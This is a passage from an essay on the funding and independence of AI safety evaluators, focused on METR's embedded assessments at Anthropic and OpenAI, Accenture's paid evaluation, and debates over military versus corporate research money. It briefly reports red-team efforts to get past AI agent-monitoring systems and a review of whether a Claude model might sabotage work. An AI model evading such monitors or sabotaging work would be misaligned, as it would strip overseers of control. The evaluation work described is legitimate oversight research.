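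Anthropic's share price will partly determine how much money arrives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day, then slipped toward $1 trillion within little more than a week. The founders' pledge would be worth about $131 billion at the first value and $75 billion at the second, a difference of roughly thirty times the field's expected philanthropy for 2026. A nonprofit that hired people based on the first-day price would be repeating a mistake some Future Fund grantees made. It would be safer from clawbacks, though, because Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately from a company with real revenue.

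### Whether safety groups depend on Anthropic's value

Some critics exaggerate when they say that the groups meant to check Anthropic now depend on how much the company is worth. The field's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook, and many of Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares yet. The Anthropic stake held by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, may already be paying for safety work, but nobody has shown that it is. The critics' claim is more plausible as a forecast for 2027 and after.

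A nonprofit's independence may also depend much more on its donors' opinions than on the value of their stock. Suppose a nonprofit gets $10 million a year from Anthropic's staff and publishes a finding so damaging that the shares fall by 5 percent. If gifts fall in proportion, it loses $500,000. If the donors take offense, or decide that the nonprofit doesn't understand AI, it could lose all $10 million.

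With thousands of donors instead of one couple, a researcher who annoyed half of them could still turn to the rest. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and some of them surely disagree with its managers. But they work for the same company, share many friends with the existing funders, and have little time to study grant proposals. Many will probably rely on Coefficient Giving or Longview for advice, in which case the new money could reinforce the field's existing preferences.

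The likely result is a selection effect. Karnofsky has argued for measures that lower risk without slowing companies down. This is reasonable, since companies are more likely to adopt such measures, but it also suits people who own shares in a fast-growing company. Transformer expects groups whose work helps Anthropic look responsible to benefit from its staff's donations, while groups that want to stop or pause AI development get little. This could happen without any employee punishing anyone. In a few years, comparing how fast the two kinds of group have grown should help test the prediction, although a difference could also mean that one kind did better work.

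Anthropic's policy recognizes the conflict of interest. The February 2026 version recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky then noted that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could meet a narrow reading of the rule and still get half its budget from people who own shares.

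The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts company money. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. The lack of a policy matters more now that more of these employees have a lot to give, because a board will find it harder to write a strict rule after someone has offered the organization $20 million.

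### Criticism of Anthropic from people with something to lose

If money from Anthropic's investors and staff had captured the field, one would expect its leading donor and its nonprofits to be careful around the time of the listing, but some of them were incautious.

In a statement published by the New York Times on the day the shares began trading, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. A slowdown could well reduce the value of the shares their nonprofit holds, so his statement is evidence against the simple theory that the stake keeps him silent. Grantees who agree with him also now have less reason to keep quiet.

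The evidence would be stronger if he had also named the nonprofit or said that he would fund groups campaigning for a slowdown. He asked all the companies to slow down together, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders less than if the company slowed down alone. Grantees also have to please the staff who assess proposals, and those staff may not share his view.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy, was much blunter. On November 18, the day before the listing, it organized the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center also criticized Anthropic for dropping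 its commitments to pause unilaterally and for lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The center's staff called the company's plans reckless in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. We can learn little about donors' influence on safety researchers from most of the famous signatories. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Oliver Hart, a Nobel-winning economist, don't depend on AI safety grants for their income. Others signed because they oppose Anthropic for different reasons, and some of them want AI to advance as fast as possible.

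Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, is a better test because his organization takes donations and had no published rule against gifts from Anthropic's staff. It was attacking people who might have become generous donors a few months later. It may have judged that they would never give it much, but it plainly felt able to say in public that the company was dangerous. Nolan quotes a similar attack from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who cofounded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September.

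The statement and the protest show that open criticism of Anthropic is fairly common. They are weaker evidence about the smaller decisions that make up most research, such as which test to run or how alarming to make a summary.

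## METR, an evaluator that refuses company money but needs company access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It refuses the companies' money, but it can't do this work without their permission, because much of the evidence is inside the companies, in unreleased models, training records and the experience of employees. METR therefore has less freedom than the Center for AI Safety, which could call Anthropic dangerous without asking the company for anything.

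### Who pays METR

METR runs mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund have also given. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help.

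That is a varied list for this field. Coefficient Giving isn't on it, although METR says it has many other donors. METR names its supporters without amounts, so one of them could provide a large share. METR doesn't seem short of money at the moment. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which rules out gifts an employee makes through a charitable fund that someone else formally controls. The rule may cost METR a lot of money once Anthropic's staff can donate most of their shares.

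METR's rule against taking company money, as worded on its website, doesn't mention former employees or outside investors. Schmidt Sciences spends Eric Schmidt's Google fortune, and Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, may have a stake in AI companies. So some of METR's funding probably depends on how well the AI industry does. But no AI company can cut METR's budget by deciding not to renew a grant.

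The companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which they normally charge for. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Strictly speaking, they are a donation in kind. If the companies stopped providing them, METR could presumably pay to use released models, leaving less money for salaries, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

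### The test for conflicts of interest

METR has a written test for deciding whether a conflict of interest matters, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Staff should list every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment and what each person contributed, then imagine publishing it all and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

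Suppose an evaluator's husband works at Anthropic. Many readers would mind if she decided how to interpret the main benchmark, but they probably wouldn't mind much if she only formatted the charts. A ban on all conflicts of interest would treat both cases the same, and it would be hard to enforce in a field where so many people know each other.

The test's weak point is that METR decides what a reasonable person would think. Its staff spend much of their time with people from AI companies and may have come to see such ties as normal. An outsider who distrusts the whole field could apply the same test honestly and get a different answer.

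### A pilot with four companies

METR's broadest assessment of 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers February 16 to March 16, describes it as a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wanted to know whether such agents could deliberately cause serious harm, whether they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

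The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public evidence about how they control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

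These are good terms for an outside researcher, and somewhat better than the academics got from Meta for the 2020 election studies, since those academics never handled the raw user data. But the assessment covered only the four companies that agreed to take part. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was not among them. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to stay out, so readers may learn the least about the most worrying developers.

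METR also has a reason to be tactful in public about what it told companies in its private reports, because it will want the same companies to take part again. Refusing their donations doesn't remove that reason. Outsiders can't check how tactful METR was because they can't compare the private and public versions.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its current models is low. It has also tested some of the company's safeguards. The table lists the 2026 assessments of Anthropic discussed here.

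| Published | What METR examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work | Evidence generally clearly represented |
| March 26 | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents | Several new vulnerabilities |
| May 8 | February risk report, section on AI doing AI research | Conclusion not adequately supported |
| November 5 | August risk report, same section | Risk was low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |
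| November 5 | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Progress about twice as fast as before |

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report for the March review, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out (METR, 2026). To test the monitoring systems, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past them.

The May review was much harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR had also found in its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it on its own.

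In the same review, METR judged Anthropic's argument but not whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence from the public. Anthropic's report depended heavily on that evidence, and METR had seen some of it through other projects.

Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected. This is the best evidence that METR can criticize the company without being shut out. It's only one case, though, and Anthropic had its own reasons to keep working with a credible critic, since a reviewer who approves of everything would do little to make the public trust the company's risk reports.

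### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

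According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Late in this period, Anthropic made its relationship with METR more formal. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what these embedded evaluators publish. However, it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

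METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR based the estimate partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

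METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the causes add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raises that to 2 times. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. One Anthropic researcher had told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything METR went inside the company to learn. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

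In return, METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right fully, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Few of the researchers in the earlier cases had a similar right. Epoch AI, for instance, needed OpenAI's permission just to name OpenAI as its funder. The right to announce redactions also gives the company a reason to redact less, because heavy redaction becomes news.

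Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

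If METR published a method for speeding up AI research, it would add to the danger it exists to study. METR also had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company can reasonably worry that its secrets might leak.

However, an outsider can't tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides something embarrassing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its progress. Competitors would like to see that analysis, but so would anyone who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue, which is arguably the most important question in the report. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting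 a report at all, but repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

The redactions also kept METR's report from meeting a standard that one of its researchers had proposed six weeks earlier. Cotra (2026) argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that third-party investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult judgment calls. She thought this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She acknowledged that redactions would make perfect transparency impossible, but said METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face breach had come fairly close.

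An evaluator's donors and friends matter less when readers can check the evidence for themselves. In November METR couldn't provide most of the key evidence, so readers had to judge METR itself, which makes its funding and social ties fair questions.

### The August report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a private version of the report, in which, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

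METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence wasn't false, since Anthropic's best guess was under two, but it left out how close to two the guess was and how uncertain the company was. METR was right to call this an understatement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress,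 and said it had not relied on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have played a part, but Anthropic could have reached the same decision alone.

This is the strongest argument for embedded evaluation, because an outsider who read only the public report could not have known that the private one was less confident. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, including the private wording, but at least in this case it let METR contradict the company rather than use that right to avoid embarrassment.

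METR's headline finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Anthropic had less reason to resist it than a drug company has to resist a report that its drug doesn't work. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after the report came out, and investors may welcome the news that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before. The finding also fits Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. The criticism of the August report, that the company had told the public less than it knew, is a better test because Anthropic had more reason to resist it.

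METR also doesn't seem to have decided in advance on its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up. Its staff had expected much less, which surprised Mowshowitz. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Evaluators that Anthropic pays

Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test the safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

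Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also a major customer, and no other organization has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

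Accenture's ties to Anthropic are much closer than METR's. A consultant who found a serious fault in Claude, which Accenture's own staff use every day, would be reporting it to a paying client. Accenture also advises companies on adopting AI, and a frightening report would hurt that work. But Accenture is huge and has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main donor.

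Anthropic said in its October update that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may meet these criteria, but its evaluation team will presumably depend on the contract for its budget. METR takes no fee, so it easily meets the financial criterion, but it has more trouble with the operational one because six of its people now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

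Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $200 million a year, while METR raised $71 million in half a year and will probably spend it over a longer period. If paid evaluation grows at that scale, most jobs for researchers who want to examine frontier models from the inside may be at firms that AI companies pay.

It is too early to say how Accenture will behave. When Anthropic announced the deal, there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An evaluator that can't repeat its tests later can't easily show whether the company fixed a problem.

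### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its pilot of embedded assessments. OpenAI can redact and can ask for a delay, and it also has a say in what the four groups examine, because each works within an agreed scope.

Having four assessors helps because if one goes easy on OpenAI, another may not, and the company would have trouble dropping one critic without the others noticing. But the agreed scope applies to all four, so they could all fail to ask the most important question, as happened in the Pymetrics audit.

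METR had already done some critical work at OpenAI. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's system for catching misbehavior by its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A company can accept a finding like this relatively easily, because it can fix the vulnerabilities. A conclusion that it should stop training a model would be much harder to accept, and would be a better test of how much freedom the assessors have.

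METR is now embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That could protect it, since it would still have work if one of them threw it out. But the two rivals also depend on the same small group for much of their outside scrutiny, so a kind of problem that METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

On November 28, Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed company ties in social media research, published a criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR. The forum had issued an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work, including that they be "meaningfully independent", but Bak-Coleman doubts that its own members meet that condition.

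He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He writes that many of the forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who has worked for OpenAI, a Georgetown research center and Longview Philanthropy.

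The Dattani example also means that two of OpenAI's four assessors, METR and Transluce, are a little less separate than they appear, which Bak-Coleman doesn't mention. Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt was at Redwood in 2024 and is now on METR's staff, and the two organizations attacked OpenAI's monitoring system together.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, with a charity funded by oil investors and an evaluator with a reassuring name. He thinks most people would be suspicious, and that METR's own test should therefore count against it. In his view, independence depends partly on what the public can be expected to believe. He anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities, and says the structure matters more than individuals' intentions.

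This is a fair challenge, but it applies METR's test too broadly. The passage he quotes is about conflicts of interest among the staff working on a particular assessment, whereas his argument is about who funds a whole network. He also treats twelve organizations as one pattern, but METR takes no company money and refuses gifts from frontier company staff, so its rules are stricter than that pattern suggests. The Cochrane review of drug trials, which he links to as a parallel, dealt with direct sponsorship, so it fits Accenture better than METR.

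The oil comparison also overlooks donors' motives. People who made money from AI and gave it to effective altruist groups mostly did so because they were afraid of AI. They are probably biased toward taking catastrophic risks seriously, and perhaps toward exaggerating them. Bak-Coleman, who calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank", presumably sees this bias as a problem too. But it would tend to produce alarming reports, whereas an oil company's friends would be expected to produce reassuring ones. An AI company might welcome either, depending on the topic.

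Most importantly, he doesn't identify a finding that METR softened or left out. Like the faculty survey by Abdalla and Abdalla, his map shows possible routes of influence but not whether anyone used them. It would be hard for him to show more because so much of METR's evidence is redacted.

METR's rules and Cotra's essay predate this criticism but address part of it. METR discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove, and Cotra proposes publishing enough evidence that readers needn't rely on an evaluator's reputation. Cotra's proposal would be a good answer if companies allowed it, but it doesn't address choices made before an investigation starts, such as which risks to investigate.

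### What better funding would fix

If a government gave METR a $1 billion endowment, with no conditions and no power to take it back, the complaints about donors would mostly disappear. Nobody could say that METR's budget depended on people with shares in AI companies, and it could pay for its own tokens. It might also be able to match the companies' salaries more closely, which would make its staff less likely to leave for a company they had just assessed.

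An endowment would do less about shared backgrounds. Few people can judge how a frontier model might evade its monitors, and many of them learned this skill at an AI company or at a nonprofit with the same donors. With an endowment, METR would still hire from this group. It could train outsiders and bar new staff from assessing their former employers, but staff would keep their friends and many of their assumptions. Evaluators who see loss of control as the main danger may examine it very well and pay little attention to other harms, such as unfair hiring software.

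The endowment would not change METR's access. Anthropic could still turn down a request for data, redact the evidence METR found most informative or end the arrangement. OpenAI could still insist on an agreed scope. METR's bargaining position would improve slightly, because it could afford to reject bad terms. But if it did, the public would know less about the company, which could hire a more agreeable evaluator.

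Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at power plants. In the United States those inspectors are federal employees, and a plant's owner can't refuse them entry. METR has desks and equipment but no right of entry. The companies have made promises, and Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Breaking that pledge would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection, but the pledge doesn't require the evaluator to be METR.

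A legal right of access would help most with the objections that changes in funding can't resolve. It could also deal with redactions, if an official with full access could decide whether a deleted passage was a trade secret or merely embarrassing. But it would make evaluators dependent on the government instead, which has its own risks, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed.

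## Arguments and surveys on which funder is the greater threat

Evaluators with a legal right of access would depend less on companies and more on a government. People have argued for decades about whether that sort of shift is worthwhile, but most criticize one kind of money without comparing it with the others. A simple way to compare their arguments is to ask how much of each would apply equally to a different funder.

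### Kuipers's refusal of military money

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has refused military funding for most of his career. Early on he studied cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way. According to The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War*, he found that the only agency interested in funding this work "wanted to build smart cruise missiles". He switched to AI in medicine and later explained his refusal in an essay, "Why don't I take military funding?"

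His main objection is moral. He is a pacifist and doesn't want his life's work to contribute to war, so a researcher who doesn't object to cruise missiles could reject this part of his case. But he also makes an argument about independence, based on what he saw happen to colleagues.

A researcher starts a project that is completely fine. When she applies to renew her grant, her program officer asks her to describe the same research with a military example. By the next renewal, money for pure research is running low, but the agency can keep funding her laboratory if she works on something the military needs. Later she has to visit commanders and persuade them that her work will help in the field. She agrees each time because her students depend on the grant, and after a decade or two she has "become a different person".

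Each renewal in this story would look harmless to someone who read only the contract. But little of this is specific to the military. A company could lead a professor from general research to its own product through the same steps, and a foundation could lead her toward its preferred theory of AI risk. She is easiest to lead this way when she has no other source of funding. Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that many fields had no alternative to defense money.

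How far that is true depends on the field. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Funding and Scientific Research* cites Subrata Ghoshroy, a whistleblower on the "Star Wars" missile defense project, who put the Pentagon's share of university research funding at 72 percent in electrical engineering but 30 percent in mathematics and computer science. By the same reasoning, an AI safety researcher may now be more exposed to this kind of drift from Coefficient Giving than from DARPA.

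Kuipers also turns down military grants for work he considers good. He told Trinity News that his refusal is a kind of testimony, which does no good unless others can plainly see it. His refusal makes sense as a protest against war, but it is too blunt a way to protect independence, because it rules out a grant with complete freedom to publish as well as a contract to build a missile.

### How the Pentagon describes basic research

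In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman found something like the first step of Kuipers's slope in the Pentagon's funding calls. They collected 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023, searched and sorted them with software, and read a selection closely.

A 2024 call for faculty fellowships invites "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, mentions aiming field artillery. Applicants therefore have reason to consider military uses before writing a proposal. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment", because researchers' promises about AI also affect what the military asks for.

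They looked for telling examples and didn't try to estimate how common such wording is. They also studied only the calls, not the research that followed. Some applicants may have added a sentence about military uses without changing their research, much as Navy officials once invented military uses for the work of young oceanographers at Woods Hole. Gururaja discloses that military funding partly supports his other work. He was still free enough to publish an attack on that funding system, but one case can't show how many others kept quiet.

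Military money can also influence research through equipment. In 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory under the Department of Energy, announced a $1.25 billion computing facility. University of Michigan STPP (2026), a science policy program at the university, describes the concern that national security money will change the direction of scientific computing there. Los Alamos researchers are to get 85 percent of the planned floor space, and university researchers will use a separate computer center in the rest. A professor who relies on those computers could feel some pressure even if a civilian agency pays for her project.

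### Bryson's reply

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, has both refused and taken military money. In the early 2000s she moved to a job in England, largely because the United States was funding only battlefield robotics in her area of AI. A few years later she sought a grant from the Air Force's research office to study how cultures vary.

In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) gives two reasons. The grant would improve the use of computer models in social science, and a better understanding of other cultures might have helped American military planners avoid mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq that led to many deaths.

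Bryson also denies that refusing the money keeps research out of military hands. She already published her code openly and couldn't know who used it. A critic of her decision, who studied the evolution of language, told Bryson she had chosen that field because nobody could use it for good or ill. Bryson's Air Force proposal was based on her own research in the same field.

This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid complicity by choosing an obscure subject, but it doesn't address the slope. Bryson concedes that the military-industrial complex helps decide how much money each discipline gets and may distort basic research. Her own move to England is an example. She could turn down battlefield robotics because universities in another country were hiring.

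### Secrecy and the purpose of a military

Secrecy more plausibly sets military funding apart. A company can sue a researcher who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a government can also prosecute someone who publishes classified results. A whole science can lose a great deal to such secrecy, as happened with the Cold War seafloor charts that the historian Naomi Oreskes studied.

But this argument applies only to defense research that officials restrict, and DARPA promises freedom to publish under its fundamental research awards. Companies also keep the details of their most advanced models secret without relying on classification law. An AI safety researcher today is probably more likely to lose evidence to a company's redactions than to security classification.

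The other argument is that armed forces exist to deter and win wars, so defense officials have good reason to fund research that makes AI weapons work, and much less reason to fund research into whether anyone should build them. Companies similarly have little reason to fund research that questions their own products, though the findings they would rather not hear are different. Some people think a military's needs are closer to those of AI safety than a company's are.

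### The case for defense-funded alignment research

AE Studio, a software company, makes this case in *AICRAFT*, an early 2026 call for applications in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio offered to use DARPA's money to test six researchers' ideas. Each researcher would get $1,000 for about four hours of work over two weeks, while AE Studio's engineers ran the experiments. The most promising projects might continue for three months.

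The argument has three steps:

- Commanders can't field an AI system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, so the Pentagon needs alignment research to succeed and can pay for it on a scale that charities can't.
- Some good ideas have no other funder. AE Studio particularly wanted proposals that applicants' employers and the field's usual donors wouldn't support.
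- The Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only make those systems less safe.

Others have argued that defense money would add to total spending on AI safety research. A company has a reason to resist spending more on safety because it may then have less to spend on making its models more capable, whereas the Pentagon could fund the work without taking anything from the companies.

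One reader of the announcement, who strongly opposed war, replied that militaries are the worst possible actors in terms of misuse and compared AE Studio to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. AE Studio answered that DARPA was paying for basic science, in the same budget category as a National Science Foundation grant, and that critics were "optimizing for the feeling of clean hands".

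The second step is the most relevant to independence. A researcher whose idea appeals to neither Anthropic nor Coefficient Giving is better off with a third place to apply, even if she dislikes that funder. The first step is only partly right, because a system can be reliable without being safe. Many commanders would want an AI model that carries out every order exactly, but such a model could be very dangerous for everyone else. The Pentagon is strongly interested in research on hidden objectives but much less interested in research on when a model should refuse an order. In its dispute with Anthropic, it treated the company's limits on Claude as a danger in themselves.

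Defense money could therefore balance company money on some questions and make the imbalance worse on others. Its value also depends on ordinary funding terms. One reader asked AE Studio who would own the data and code and what researchers would have to do before they could publish. Another asked who would decide whether the program grew, and what those people thought alignment was for. AE Studio said that it would judge the proposals itself, but it recommends the successful pilots to DARPA, so an applicant who hopes for the extension has to consider both organizations.

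### Companies as sellers of the system

The case against company money is simpler. A company that sells an AI system usually earns more if outsiders judge the system safe, and the company can use grants, contracts or access to reward or punish them. A military funder usually has more reason to want the truth, as the Navy did about sonar.

This case is strong when researchers study the funder's product, but much weaker when a company pays for general work, such as a mathematical theory of how models learn. It can also apply to defense agencies. An officer who has spent years championing an AI drone may be almost as eager as its manufacturer to hear that it works.

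The best objection is that unsafe products hurt the companies that sell them. A bank that loses money because of a faulty model can sue or choose another supplier, so the developer has a reason to pay for honest tests for such faults. But if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, most of the victims would not be customers, and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay. Companies' self-interest therefore protects honest research on everyday reliability much better than research on the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about most.

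Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google before becoming president of the Signal Foundation, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that technology companies' power over research extends far beyond grants. In her view, the AI progress celebrated in the 2010s came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies controlled, and only to a small extent from new scientific ideas. She concludes that these companies have gained great influence over the field because modern AI depends on their resources. Even a professor with a government grant may need access to these resources.

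She compares this to the military's earlier hold on science. Shah (2025) quotes her warning in *The steep cost of capture* about the cost of capture "whether military or industrial", which comes from a passage on how past patrons punished whistleblowers and discouraged dissent. Her comparison suggests that companies are about as bad as the Cold War military, not that they are worse. No technology company dominates research funding the way defense agencies dominated physics in the 1950s. The closest parallel is in equipment. Few physicists could use a large particle accelerator without the Atomic Energy Commission's money, and few AI researchers can study a frontier model without a company's consent.

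Researchers can test open-weight models without permission, which allows a lot of independent safety research. But these tests don't show whether an unreleased model is dangerous or whether a company's monitoring works, so Whittaker's argument is more convincing about evaluators than about the field as a whole.

Companies and the military are also getting harder to separate. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms for a Pentagon deal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff. Google later signed a deal that, according to the former employee, had no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance by AI. This account is one-sided and comes from someone who resigned over the deal. If it is accurate, a Google researcher who wrote about the risks of military AI would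 be criticizing both her employer's product and its customer.

### Donors whom nobody can remove

Donors don't answer to voters as governments do, or to customers as companies do. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made a general version of this argument in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving. Reich defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". That makes it a form of power, and he thinks citizens of a democracy should scrutinize it as they would any other. He also asks why donors should get tax breaks and so little oversight for promoting their own idea of the good.

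Berger replied that governments and markets both neglect people who have neither votes nor money. The people who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, so American politicians don't have to care about them. A donor to AI safety could make the same argument about future generations.

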